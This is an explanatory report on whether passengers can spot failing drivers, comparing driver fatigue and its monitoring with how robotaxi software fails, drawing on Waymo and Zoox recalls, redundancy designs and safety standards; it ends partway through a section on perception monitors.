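A microsleep is a lapse into sleep that lasts only seconds. One of the bus drivers in the paired clips had one and nearly hit the road barrier a few minutes after the sleepy clip ended. None of the ten experts had picked that clip. Some sign may have appeared in between, but an expert who watched the driver for half a minute and then looked away would have had no reason to worry. Optalert, a company that sells drowsiness detectors, says in *Driver drowsiness ground truths compared* that microsleeps can also happen with the eyes open. If so, even a passenger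 watching the driver's face could miss one.

Sudden illness, such as a seizure or a cardiac arrest, can disable a driver who looked well a moment earlier. Euro NCAP (2024), the European programme that rates the safety of new cars, includes an "unresponsive driver" in a draft test protocol and names sudden sickness and extreme fatigue as the likely causes. The protocol also covers how the vehicle should respond to an impaired driver. Having the vehicle respond makes sense for sudden illness, because a passenger in the back could not have foreseen the collapse or reached the pedals.

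A driver can be thinking about something else while their eyes are on the road and their hands are on the wheel. A passenger sees nothing wrong until the driver brakes late.

In all these cases the human driver gives a passenger little more to go on than an automated system does during a silent failure.

### What passengers do, and whether their presence helps

Noticing that a driver is tired or inattentive helps only if the passenger acts on it. Observers do step in during research drives. GlobalAutoRegs' *EDR and Driver Drowsiness and Attention Warning (DDAW) recording duration* summarises a road test with 24 professional truck drivers, ten of whom stopped or were asked to stop when they drove short of sleep. But the people supervising such tests have a duty to watch, and the driver has agreed in advance that they may end the drive.

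A taxi passenger who notices that the driver is tired or inattentive can only try to persuade them to stop. The passenger must be sure enough of what they saw to risk offending a stranger, and the driver must then agree. The passenger may also miss the signs because they are looking at a phone, dozing, or leaving the driver to watch the road, as one of Deng and He's interviewees did. A front-seat passenger who knows the driver is better placed to act because they can suggest a break or offer to drive.

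A passenger who notices no signs of tiredness or inattention may also affect how well the driver drives. Conversation could keep a sleepy driver awake or distract an alert one. A driver may take more care with a child in the car and less with friends who enjoy speed. The net effect could therefore be good or bad, and may depend on who is in the car.

The sleepiness experiments cannot show whether passengers affect crash risk, because every Swedish motorway drive had two researchers on board and there were no solo drives for comparison. Ordinary crash statistics are also inconclusive. People driving home alone after a night shift are more likely to be tired than people taking their family out on a Sunday, so they would crash more often even if passengers had no effect. A fair comparison would have to match drivers, hours and roads.

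### Warning systems and driver-monitoring cameras

Carmakers now build some of this monitoring into cars. Since 7 July 2026, all new cars and vans in the European Union have needed a system that warns distracted drivers, according to the European Commission's *Safer cars, safer roads* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2025) records that the UN's World Forum, which sets vehicle regulations for many countries, adopted a regulation based on the European one in March 2026.

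The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/...* (2023) require a car travelling at 50 km/h or more to warn a driver who has looked well below the road, for example at their lap or a low screen, for 3.5 seconds. Between 20 and 50 km/h, the limit is 6 seconds. In 3.5 seconds, a car covers about 49 metres at 50 km/h and about 107 metres at 110 km/h. The rule does not strictly require a camera facing the driver, as Collision Repair Mag's *Eyes On* points out, but the car must detect where the driver is looking.

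A camera-based distraction warning system is likely to detect that a driver is looking down at a phone more reliably than any passenger, because it monitors the driver continuously and its camera faces the driver's eyes, which a person in the back cannot see. The warning must include a sound or a vibration as well as a light. If the carmaker chooses a sound, it also alerts the passenger to a lapse they would have missed.

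The rule has gaps, though. Looking through the windscreen never counts as distraction, so systems don't have to detect that a driver is lost in thought, though they may. The rule also doesn't clearly require a warning for a driver who repeatedly looks down for three seconds at a time, with proper looks at the road in between. Drivers can switch the warnings off until the next time the car starts. When authorities spot-check a system, the test driver normally has no glasses, hat, mask or beard, so a pass is weak evidence of how well the system works for drivers with any of these.

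Sleepiness has been harder to regulate. The European Commission has applied separate rules for drowsiness warnings since July 2022, and its performance requirements take into account "the relative immaturity of existing technologies". The car must warn drivers when they reach level 8 on the Karolinska scale, which means they are making some effort to stay awake. In the truck test, 17 of the 24 drivers reached that level at night, after 56 minutes on average. The system is required to switch on only above 70 km/h, so a tired taxi driver in city traffic may never get a warning.

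These systems estimate sleepiness mainly from steering and lane position, and the Swedish results cast some doubt on that method. Anund and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.08) on the motorway between how much the car wandered in its lane and how sleepy the driver felt. They suspected that differences between drivers and changes in the road hid the effect. In Uchiyama and colleagues' simulator, where the road was nearly the same each time, the correlation was about 0.6. European rules let manufacturers validate their systems in a simulator with as few as ten people if they document the simulator's limitations, so a system could pass there and do worse on the road.

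Observers can also tell little about a driver from the steering when the car steers itself, and drivers may be sleepier then. *Supervision of a self-driving vehicle unmasks latent sleepiness* reports that people felt sleepier after supervising a self-driving car than after driving themselves.

Cameras can look for sleepiness, but they rely on many of the same signs as people do. Eye closure, gaze and head position usually change only after alertness has dropped considerably, according to Nomura, Yoshida and colleagues (2025) in *Drowsiness Classification in Young Drivers Based on Facial Near-Infrared Images*. Kundinger, Sofra and Riener (2020) note in *Assessment of the Potential of Wrist-Worn Wearable Sensors for Driver Drowsiness Detection* that sunglasses, poor light and an unusual sitting position can also defeat a camera. Signals from the body, such as heart rhythm, change earlier. In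 a simulator, Kundinger and colleagues detected drowsiness from wristband heart data with accuracies above 92 percent, especially when they had trained the software on the same person. A taxi firm could ask its drivers to wear such a wristband, but a passenger could not tell whether it worked.

Nomura and colleagues tried to detect drowsiness earlier by using software to analyse infrared images of the face. In a pilot study with ten young adults in a simulator, it separated alert drivers from those with any degree of drowsiness about 90 percent of the time. The drowsiness labels came from people who had watched the drivers' faces on video, and Kundinger and colleagues also labelled their data using video ratings, so accuracy in these studies partly means agreement with human observers. The results of Uchiyama and colleagues suggest that experienced raters are a reasonable standard when they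 work from clear, close video. However, the bus-driver clips from real roads show that ten experts can all make the same mistake, which software trained on their answers would reproduce.

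## How automated driving systems fail, and which failures can be seen

A tired driver's failures start in the body, where some signs may be visible. An automated driving system can fail at any point from its sensors to its wheels. Whether anyone in the car could see the failure coming depends largely on where it starts and whether the system can detect it.

### From the sensors to the wheels

Engineers usually divide automated driving into stages that repeat many times a second. In the sensing stage, software uses data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) to identify the lanes, signs, vehicles and people around the car. Prediction estimates where the vehicles and people will move over the next few seconds. Planning chooses a path and a speed, and control turns that plan into steering, braking and acceleration. Some newer systems use one large neural network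 for several of these stages, but the division still helps to locate a failure.

An error at an early stage carries through to the later ones. If the sensing software misses an object, the planning software can still produce a smooth path straight towards it. The driving may seem competent until the car reaches the object.

Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026) mentions an earlier recall of Waymo cars over how they detected and responded to poles and similar fixed objects. A car that failed to detect a pole would not brake for it, so a passenger would feel nothing unusual before the collision.

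Waymo issued another earlier recall because its software could wrongly predict how a towed vehicle would move. This movement is hard to predict because a towed vehicle may not be facing the way it is travelling. With this fault, a car can detect the vehicle correctly and still steer into its path.

A Waymo recall over school buses probably involved a planning failure. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a defect report filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, Waymo described cars that stopped for a school bus and then set off again while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. The cars had evidently detected the bus, since they stopped for it.

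None of these recalls began with a control failure, so this example is hypothetical. Suppose the plan calls for hard braking, but a faulty electronic brake controller delivers half the force. Or suppose the brakes work, but the software overestimates the grip on an icy road. In both cases, the passenger would feel the same thing, a car that slows too little, and only once braking had begun.

### Parts that break and systems that misjudge

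The faulty brake controller and the icy road are examples of different types of failure, which separate international standards cover. ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, covers hazards caused by malfunctions in a car's electrical or electronic systems. These malfunctions include component faults, in which a part stops working as built, such as a dead camera or a computer that shuts down. They also include design errors that make a part depart from its specification, such as a software bug present since the car left the factory.

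ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, covers hazards that arise without a malfunction. It attributes them to functional insufficiencies, meaning that the specification does not deal properly with a situation or the system does not perform well enough in it. The insufficiency is always present in the car, but it causes harm only under a triggering condition, such as low sun or an unusual arrangement of cones.

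The standard also distinguishes known hazardous scenarios from unknown ones. Developers can test the car in a known scenario, change the software to handle it, or keep the car out of it. They can hardly design a specific warning for a scenario nobody has thought of.

The line between the two types is less clear for software that learns from examples. An engineer can specify the voltage a part should deliver, but not the correct output for every image a camera might record. When such software fails to detect a traffic cone, it can be hard to tell whether the software departed from its specification or the specification was too vague.

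The distinction still matters to people in the car because a broken part often leaves evidence that the system can check, such as missing data, an abnormal voltage, or readings from one sensor that conflict with the others. Health monitoring, the automatic checking of a system's own parts, may catch this and trigger a message or a stop. The "sensor lost" message that worried one of Deng and He's interviewees was presumably an example. When every part works as built but the system misjudges the road, these checks may detect nothing.

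The table below compares typical cases. Its entries are judgements, not measurements.

| Failure | Early sign in the car | Does the system detect it? | What a person in the car would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| A part stops working | A fault message, if the designers provided one | Usually, if it checks that part | The message, or the car pulling over |
| A part slowly gets worse, such as a lens collecting dirt | Possibly a message | Only if it checks for this, and perhaps late | Often nothing until the driving suffers |
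| The system misses or misreads a hazard | Usually none | No | Normal driving, then the hazard |
| The system detects a hazard but responds wrongly | Usually none, though a screen may show the hazard | It detects the hazard, but not its own mistake | A partial response, such as slowing, then the hazard |

### A car that detected the flood and drove on

Waymo's 2026 recalls give detailed examples of misjudgement. Such recalls rarely require a workshop visit, because Waymo owns the vehicles and can change their software remotely or restrict where and when they drive.

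In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo described an event on 20 April, which Geo News places in San Antonio, Texas, during extreme weather. An empty car reached a flooded section of road with a speed limit of 40 mph (64 km/h). The system detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed the car and kept going. Waymo defined the defect as the system's tendency to "slow but not stop" for such water on faster roads, and warned that entering the water could lead to a loss of control.

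The system had therefore detected the hazard and responded to it, but not strongly enough. Waymo did not report any broken part. NHTSA's letter to the company, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), lists the defect under "electrical system", but that heading includes a subcategory for self-driving systems and does not mean that an electrical part failed.

A passenger in that car could probably have seen the water and felt the car slow. Slowing usually means that a driver has noticed a hazard and is dealing with it, so it could have reassured the passenger when they had reason to worry.

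The recall covered 3,791 driving systems, and Waymo estimated that 100 percent of them had the defect, which was in software that all the cars shared. A car with the defect would not necessarily have driven into every flood, since that would also depend on the road, the water and what the sensors detected.

Waymo changed its maps and weather restrictions on the same day to keep cars away from faster roads with a high risk of flooding. These changes made its cars less likely to encounter deep water but did not correct how they responded to it. The company was still developing a final remedy when it submitted the report on 6 May. That month it also paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The April restrictions were probably not enough.

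NHTSA's form has fields for the cause of the defect and for "any warning that can occur", and Waymo left both blank in its report. The blank warning field does not show whether the cars could have given a warning.

### Into the construction zones

The next recall involved more cars and at least two kinds of mistake. Waymo listed 13 events in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), submitted on 17 June. One was on 11 April and five were on 19 April, all in Phoenix, Arizona. The cars did not recognise freeway ramp closure signs and drove past them into construction zones that the road authorities had planned.

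Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to help its cars respond better to closures. Then, on 18 May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed freeway lanes with active construction. The company restricted freeway driving again the next day.

Waymo said that in the Bay Area events the system failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. The first is a sensing error and the second is a planning error. A car could make either error with all its sensors and computers in working order.

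A passenger could not tell from the car's movement whether the software had missed the cones or had detected them and given them too little weight. In either case, the car would pass between the cones at speed. But people could see evidence of the danger on the road. A couple whose robotaxi drove through a construction zone in May told CBS News about the signs and lights.

The recall covered 3,871 systems, and Waymo again estimated that all of them had the defect. Its report does not include the number of construction zones its cars handled correctly that spring, so we cannot calculate a failure rate from the 13 events. The warning field is blank in this report too, and we can conclude no more from that than we could for the flood.

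On 2 July, Waymo submitted an amended version of NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* that detailed the remedy. New software improved the recognition of construction zones and gave them more weight relative to other hazards. It also made a car slow down when it detected that it might already be inside a zone, a useful safeguard because it did not depend on the car having made the right decision about entering. Waymo also made it easier for remote assistance staff, who advise the system from outside the vehicle, to help a car that had entered a zone.

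The company started installing the software on 16 June and began returning to freeways on 25 June. By 29 June, every vehicle that could drive without a person at the wheel had the update.

### The November recalls and the freeway ban

The remedy did not end the problem. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports from the recall documents that Waymo's cars were involved in eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. According to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026), the last three came three days after the company restricted its operations to reduce its cars' exposure to closures.

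*Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes two incidents near San Francisco that drew the attention of California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the state's permits for driverless cars. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another Waymo car tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles on Interstate 280.

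In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan describes a traffic break that police ran on Interstate 280. In a traffic break, a patrol car with its lights on weaves slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass, which clears the road ahead for work or an accident scene. Hogan found the manoeuvre confusing the first time he met it, but still slowed down and stayed behind. He argues that driving is partly social, and that software has trouble when people improvise rules on the spot.

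His explanation is plausible for the traffic break but less so for construction zones, which are a routine part of freeway driving. Some of the closures in Phoenix had been planned in advance, and Waymo knew about the problem by April. Freeway closures had become what ISO 21448 calls a known hazardous scenario, and the company had still not made its cars handle them reliably.

The DMV restricted Waymo's permit on 11 November, barring its driverless cars from all California freeways. In a statement quoted by CBS News, the DMV said the cars "pose an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. It said the latest incidents had happened despite an earlier restriction and the corrections Waymo made after May. Before its cars can return to freeways, Waymo must provide evidence that they can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency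 vehicles and other roadway situations.

By 17 November, Waymo had also suspended freeway trips in other states, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). The pause affected Phoenix, Miami and Austin as well as the Bay Area and Los Angeles, but trips on ordinary streets continued. Waymo told Engadget (*Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*) that the encounters on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions and that it had stopped freeway driving elsewhere "to evaluate our performance".

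The absence of injuries is only somewhat reassuring, because a car can pass through a closed lane without harm if the workers happen to be further along. The DMV was judging the danger the cars created, so it did not have to wait for one to hit somebody.

Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November. One, numbered 26E086, concerns closed freeway lanes and covers 4,488 vehicles. Rivers reports that the remedy for now is to keep the cars off freeways. As with the floods, the company is avoiding the conditions in which the defect matters while it works on a fix.

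The other recall, 26E087, concerns police officers who direct traffic by hand. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that it followed a collision, which AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* dates to 8 May. An officer had signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it did. Cross traffic then blocked the car's view of the officer, the intersection appeared clear, and the car rolled forward into the path of another vehicle.

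A crash report in NHTSA's data appears to describe the same collision. It happened in Austin that month, at 8 mph (13 km/h), with no reported injuries. The car's sensors could all have been working, since no sensor can see through a passing vehicle. A human driver would normally remember that the officer had told them to wait, but the system apparently had no way to keep treating the instruction as valid once the officer was out of view.

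A passenger would have had good reason to feel safe while the car waited, because it had just done something difficult correctly. The first sign of the failure was that the car started to move.

### Why these failures differ from fatigue

Sleepiness usually builds up, as it did on the Swedish night drives, so a passenger who misses it at first may notice it later. The Austin car's driving did not get gradually worse as it approached the intersection. It obeyed the officer, then the view changed, and within moments it made a dangerous decision. Someone who had watched it closely for an hour beforehand might have noticed nothing wrong, because the situation that exposed the weakness had not yet arisen.

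The warning signs for this kind of failure are therefore mostly outside the car. Cones, standing water and police lights are signs that the system is about to enter a difficult situation, much as a yawn is a sign that a driver may be about to struggle. But they are poor predictors of failure unless the passenger knows which situations the software handles badly. A passenger who worried at every one would have many false alarms, because cars also pass cones and police officers without trouble.

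Human drivers can also fail without warning. A healthy-looking driver can have a seizure, and an attentive one can suddenly misread a junction. An automated car can deteriorate gradually as dirt collects on a lens or a part wears out. Fatigue is only one cause of human error, and even a wide-awake driver may misjudge a traffic break if they have never encountered one.

Robotaxis also differ from human drivers because they share software, as one of Deng and He's interviewees pointed out. A taxi driver's yawn reveals little about other drivers, but when a Waymo car drove past a ramp closure sign in Phoenix, it exposed a weakness that thousands of other cars also had.

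An invented example shows how this changes the risk. Suppose ten cars approach the same closed lane, and each has a 1 percent chance of entering it. The expected number of cars that enter is 0.1 whether people or software are driving. If ten human drivers make their mistakes independently, the chance that seven or more enter is

P(7 or more) ≈ 120 × 0.01⁷ ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻¹²

or about one in a trillion. (There are 120 ways to choose seven cars out of ten.) If identical software responds identically in all ten cars, either all of them enter or none do. The chance that seven or more enter is then 1 percent, about ten billion times higher, even though the average number of mistakes has not changed.

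Real cases fall in between. A badly marked closure can mislead many human drivers on the same night, and two robotaxis may approach the same cones from slightly different angles or in different traffic. But the events in Waymo's recalls did cluster, with five in Phoenix on 19 April, seven in the Bay Area on 18 May and three on Route 101 on 5 November. Shared software is a likely reason, though the Bay Area cars may also have met the same confusing cone layout.

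Sharing software has an advantage too. Waymo installed its construction-zone update in every driverless vehicle in 13 days, faster than any taxi firm could retrain thousands of people. Developing an update takes longer. The company began sending out its correction for hand signals in mid-September, according to AutoSpies, four months after the crash, and finished on 6 November. Each car still had the weakness exposed by the crash until it received the update.

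An update can also leave every car with a problem that the developers believe they have solved. The closed-lane incidents resumed in the autumn, after the whole fleet had received the June software. NHTSA is now examining whether this also happened with school buses. The Straits Times reports that most of the violations under investigation happened after Waymo said it had deployed a fix.

The shared defect also explains why California barred the whole fleet from its freeways after incidents involving only a few cars. If three taxi drivers had driven into a construction zone, the state could have suspended only those three. Removing three robotaxis would have achieved very little, because their replacements would have run the same software.

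## How redundancy and health monitoring work, and what they miss

If a robotaxi's steering or main computer fails, nobody in the car can take over, so the car needs a built-in backup. Redundancy means that a second part or channel can do the job if the first one fails. It depends on health monitoring, the system's automatic checks of its own parts. To handle a failure of the main computer, the car must both detect the failure and have something else that can still steer and brake.

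*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020) explains why a driverless car needs more redundancy and health monitoring than an ordinary one. If the steering or braking system partly fails in an ordinary car, a human driver can still steer or press the pedal. A driverless car has to detect the fault itself and keep enough control to stop. Waymo judged that the single steering and braking systems then available failed too often, so it specifies duplicate actuators, the devices that turn the wheels and apply the brakes.

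### From a fault to a safe stop

Suppose a robotaxi's main computer freezes while the car is travelling at 100 km/h. In a typical design, each important part sends a short "alive" signal at fixed intervals, say every 10 milliseconds, and a separate timer checks that it arrives. (The timings here are invented.) The signal usually includes a counter that goes up by one each time, so that a frozen part repeating its last message can be detected. After three missed signals, or 30 milliseconds, the timer reports a problem, by which time the car has travelled about 0.8 metres.

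An alive signal shows when a part has stopped working, but not when it is running and producing wrong values. To catch wrong values, the system can compare two sources that should match. Waymo (2020) claims in its safety report that its cars have two inertial measurement systems that track the car's movement and check each other. If they disagree, at least one is wrong, but the system needs further evidence, such as the speed of the wheels, to tell which.

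A plausibility check compares a reading with what is physically possible. If a speed sensor's reading jumps from 50 to 90 km/h in a tenth of a second, the car would have had to accelerate at about 11 times the force of gravity, so the sensor is almost certainly faulty. A reading that drifts by 1 km/h over an hour would pass the same check.

The system must then decide whether an odd reading is a fault or a momentary glitch. If it reacts to every glitch, the car will keep stopping needlessly, but if it waits too long, the car will drive on bad data. Designers usually require the problem to persist for a set time before the system declares a fault. If confirming the frozen computer takes 100 milliseconds and switching to the backup takes another 100, the car travels about 6.4 metres after the freeze before the backup takes control. If a person took two seconds to respond, roughly the average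 in the test-track study that Schwarz and colleagues cited, the car would travel about 56 metres. The backup can be this quick only if it is already running and has current data about the road.

The last step is to reach a minimal risk condition, usually a stop. Some risk remains, because other drivers can hit a car that has stopped in a freeway lane. Waymo's response therefore depends on the fault and the traffic, according to Webb and colleagues. After a total failure, low-level computers apply the brakes. If the system is only degraded, the driving software keeps control and drives somewhere better, such as a side street where roadside assistance can reach the car.

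Motional, a robotaxi developer backed by Hyundai, describes a similar arrangement in its *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* (2026). When monitors on individual components and subsystems detect a fault, they start a minimal risk manoeuvre, which brings the car to its minimal risk condition.

As a Fox News column from August 2026 points out, remote assistance staff cannot substitute for the backup because they advise the car but do not drive it.

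### Stopping and driving on

Engineers call a design fail-safe if it prevents harm when something goes wrong, often by shutting down, and fail-operational if it keeps working despite the fault. A factory machine can usually be fail-safe because it stops when the power is cut. But if a driverless car lost power to its steering and brakes at 100 km/h, it would keep moving with nothing in control, so it must be fail-operational at least until it has stopped.

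Zoox (2021), Amazon's robotaxi company, says in its second safety report that it aims to make its vehicles fail-operational as far as possible, so that they can finish a ride despite a fault. If one of a vehicle's two main batteries malfunctions, it can disconnect itself and the other can power everything for the rest of the trip. If both fail, two 12-volt packs provide enough power to pull over, switch on the hazard lights and open the doors.

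Waymo's design has moved in the same direction. In 2020, the company described a secondary computer that ran in the background and could bring the car to a safe stop. *A look under our trunk* (2026), an August company post, compares the current computers to two independent engines. The computers normally work as one unit, and if one has a fault, the other takes over. The post does not specify whether the remaining computer would finish the trip or only stop the car.

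The table compares the two companies' claims about their designs. Waymo's computing entry and Zoox's collision-check entry date from 2026, and the rest come from the 2020 and 2021 reports, so details may have changed.

| Function | Waymo | Zoox |
|---|---|---|
| Computing and control | Two computers, either of which can take over | Two motion units that monitor each other, each able to coordinate steering and speed |
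| Steering | Two motor systems with separate controllers and power supplies | Steering at both ends, either of which is enough |
| Braking | A full secondary braking system | Two control units, plus a parking brake run by a separate system |
| Power | Two independent sources for critical systems | Two main batteries and two 12-volt packs |
| Collision check | Separate collision-avoidance systems | A separate check of the planned path |

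Zoox also wires its vehicle so that either battery can power either motor. If the front battery and the rear motor both fail, the rear battery can still power the front motor. The vehicle would be unable to move if each battery could power only the motor at its own end.

If one of a car's two computers fails, the car can keep driving only by relying on the other. Suppose the remaining computer has a 0.0001 chance of failing in any hour. The chance that it fails is about one in 300,000 during a two-minute drive to a side street, and about one in 30,000 during the remaining 20 minutes of a trip. Finishing the trip is ten times as risky in this respect, but both risks are small, and stopping at once on a freeway could easily be worse. The failure rate here is invented, and the calculation assumes that whatever disabled the first computer does not also threaten the second.

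### When one cause disables both

The same illustrative failure rate shows how much that assumption matters. Let p be the chance that one computer fails in a given hour, 0.0001. If the two computers fail independently, the chance that both fail in the same hour is

p² = 0.0001 × 0.0001 = 0.00000001

or one in 100 million. Now suppose that 2 percent of failures are common-cause failures, in which one cause disables the main part and its backup together. Engineers often write this share as β. It adds

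βp = 0.02 × 0.0001 = 0.000002

or one in 500,000, which is 200 times larger than the risk from independent failures.

In a fleet of 4,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day, independent failures would disable both computers in some car about once every seven years, while common-cause failures would do so about once every 12 or 13 days. A third computer would make the independent risk negligible, but a cause that disabled all three would occur just as often. Making each computer ten times more reliable would cut the independent risk a hundredfold but the common-cause risk only tenfold.

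Possible common causes include a power cut, water, heat, or a crash that damages the place where both computers sit. Waymo's August post describes a link between the computers and the vehicle's liquid cooling, but does not specify whether each computer has its own cooling circuit. If they share one, a leak could overheat both. Software can also be a common cause, because a bug that crashes one computer on certain data will crash an identical computer processing the same data.

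Designers reduce β by separating the parts and making them different from each other. Waymo says it has separate power sources and duplicate communication lines for critical controls. Zoox manages its parking brake separately, so a fault in the main braking controls is less likely to affect it. Connecting parts can reduce this separation. Zoox's cross-connected batteries can back each other up, but a faulty one might disable both unless it reliably disconnects itself.

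Zoox (2025) claims in a brochure that its vehicle's battery and powertrain have no single point of failure, meaning that the loss of any one part would not stop them working. Even if that is true, the vehicle could still have a high rate of common-cause failures, in which one event, such as a flood, disables both a part and its backup.

The true value of β is hard to establish from driving. The Next Web's *Zoox has shown its safety workings* (2026) gives Zoox's total as three million miles. At an assumed average of 20 mph (32 km/h), that is 150,000 hours, in which the invented figures predict 0.3 common-cause failures, so a record with none would be weak evidence that the cars do better than those figures. The Fox News column reports more than 220 million miles for Waymo up to March 2026, or about 11 million hours at the same speed. Over that distance, the figures predict 22 common-cause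 failures, but only 0.1 double failures if all failures are independent. A count of Waymo's double failures, which its August post does not include, would therefore be informative.

### A backup that is already dead

A backup can also fail long before anyone needs it. If the main brakes work every day, nobody may notice that the secondary brakes have failed and that the car has only one working braking system.

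Diagnostic coverage measures how well health monitoring prevents this. It is the share of a part's dangerous faults that the automatic checks detect, with each kind of fault weighted by how often it occurs:

diagnostic coverage = (rate of dangerous faults that the checks detect) / (rate of all dangerous faults)

Suppose a backup develops dangerous faults at a rate of 0.0001 per hour, and mechanics repair every detected fault at once. Only undetected faults then accumulate. The chance that the backup is dead after t hours without a full inspection is

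P(dead) = 1 − e^(−(1 − DC) × 0.0001 × t)

where DC is the diagnostic coverage. The table uses these illustrative inputs.

| Hours since full inspection | No checks | 90% coverage | 99% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 5,000 | 39% | 4.9% | 0.5% |

A robotaxi that drives ten hours a day reaches 5,000 hours in about 16 months. With no checks, there would by then be a 39 percent chance that its backup was already dead when the main part failed. The chance of losing both in a given hour would be about 0.00004, roughly 20 times the common-cause risk in the earlier example. With checks that cover 99 percent of faults, it would be about 0.0000005, a quarter of the common-cause risk, so reducing common causes would make more sense than improving the checks.

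Waymo's 2020 report claims that the system runs "thousands of checks every second", but the number of checks is weak evidence of coverage, because even a thousand voltage readings will not reveal a scratched lens. Zoox's 2021 report describes its two motion units as having an extremely low likelihood of undetected failure. This amounts to a claim of high coverage, but the report gives no figure.

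How a car uses its backup also affects how easily faults can be found. When a backup computer shares the work all day, as in Waymo's current design, there are many opportunities to detect a fault. Secondary brakes that sit idle need a deliberate test, for example before the car leaves the depot each morning.

Developers can estimate coverage by causing faults on purpose and recording how many the monitors detect. *The Zoox Safety Case Framework* (2026), written by Zoox and published by CleanTechnica, describes such fault-injection tests in software and on hardware connected to a simulation. Zoox also calculates whether its hardware meets its safety requirements, given the known faults and the diagnostic coverage. The result depends on how complete the list of known faults is. If engineers have not thought of a way for a connector to corrode, they will neither inject that fault nor count it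 as missed.

### What standards and regulations require

ISO 26262, the standard for malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems, includes reference targets for this kind of coverage. For hazards at its strictest level, the targets are to cover at least 99 percent of the faults that could cause harm on their own and 90 percent of the hidden faults, such as the dead backup brake, that become dangerous only when something else fails too.

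Webb and colleagues explain that the standard grades each hazard by its probability, its severity and its controllability, which is how well the people involved could avoid the harm. In an ordinary car, a fault is more controllable if the driver can still brake. Designers of a robotaxi cannot count on a driver to do this, so the same fault may need a stricter grade.

Robotaxi companies in the United States decide for themselves how closely to follow the ISO 26262 standard. In 2026, Zoox said it followed the ISO 26262 process for its vehicle platform, including sensors, computers and the controllers for steering and brakes. Motional says it applies "tailored" versions of ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and UL 4600. ISO 21448 covers hazards that occur without a malfunction. UL 4600 requires a company to argue, with evidence, that its vehicle is acceptably safe, but does not prescribe the design. Waymo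 wrote in 2020 that it did not rely strictly on ISO 26262, partly because examining parts one at a time can miss hazards that arise from their interaction. That criticism is reasonable, but not following the standard strictly makes it harder for outsiders to know what requirements Waymo's cars have to meet.

Some regulators outside the United States have made self-checks compulsory. UN Regulation No. 157, which has covered Level 3 lane-keeping systems since 2021, requires a system to check itself for failures and confirm its performance at all times. For example, the system can confirm after the car starts that its sensors have detected something at least as far away as their declared range. This is a stronger test than an alive signal, which a sensor can send even when its lens is covered in mud. The regulation also requires the car to perform a "minimum risk manoeuvre" if the driver does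 not respond to a takeover request.

### Two computers with the same misjudgement

All these measures protect much less against misjudgements than against component faults. Two identical computers running the same software on the same sensor data will normally produce the same result. If the software wrongly treats standing water as shallow enough to cross, both computers will plan to cross it, and a cross-check between them will detect no fault.

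According to SiliconANGLE, Waymo included two of its custom chips so that one can take over if the other goes offline. But the car would be just as likely to enter a closed freeway lane when running on the second chip.

Using different kinds of sensor helps more, because they have different weaknesses. A camera can read the colour of a traffic light but struggles in the dark. Lidar measures distance equally well by day and night, and radar still works in fog. But one condition can impair several sensors at once, and the software still has to interpret what they record. Zoox's vehicles have cameras, lidar and radar, but in July 2026 the company recalled 105 driving systems because the software might fail to detect heavy smoke and let the vehicle drive into it (NHTSA, 2026).

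A company can also add a second program that works differently from the main one. Zoox says it has a separate collision check, with its own perception and algorithms, that judges whether the main system's planned path is safe and can intervene if it is not. Waymo's 2020 report describes independent systems that slow or stop the car if the main system fails to detect or respond to an object in its path. Such a check can be much simpler than a complete driver because it only has to recognise when the car is about to hit something.

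The added protection depends on whether both programs find the same situations difficult. Suppose cars meet a million hazards, of which 10,000 are hard to detect, for example because of low sun. The main system misses 100 of the hard ones and none of the others. The second program misses half the hard ones and about 5,000 easy ones, so it misses 1 percent overall. If its misses were unrelated to the main system's, it would miss 1 percent of the 100 and leave one hazard undetected by both. But all 100 are hard, so it misses half of them and leaves 50. The second program halves the number of misses instead of cutting it a hundredfold, even if its designers never shared a line of code with the main team. (These numbers are invented.)

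A collision check also detects only objects the car might hit. It might prevent a crash with a pole, but it would probably not have kept Waymo's cars out of construction zones, because a closed lane can be empty for hundreds of metres.

A separate system can cover part of a weakness. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), Zoox reported that a stopped or very slow vehicle could, in rare cases, lose track of a person lying right beside it and start to move. A parallel system detected impacts and notified remote staff, so it could help if the vehicle had hit the person, but it would not detect someone who had fallen next to a stationary vehicle.

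### Monitors that estimate when perception is unreliable

Another approach is to use perception monitors, programs that estimate, as the car drives, how reliable its interpretation of the road is. Some check the quality of the sensor data. Zoox's 2021 report describes a "robot monitor" that detects when debris, damage or an internal fault has degraded a sensor. The vehicle can then clean the sensor, slow down or stop. Because it can drive in either direction, it can also limit itself to the direction in which that sensor matters less.

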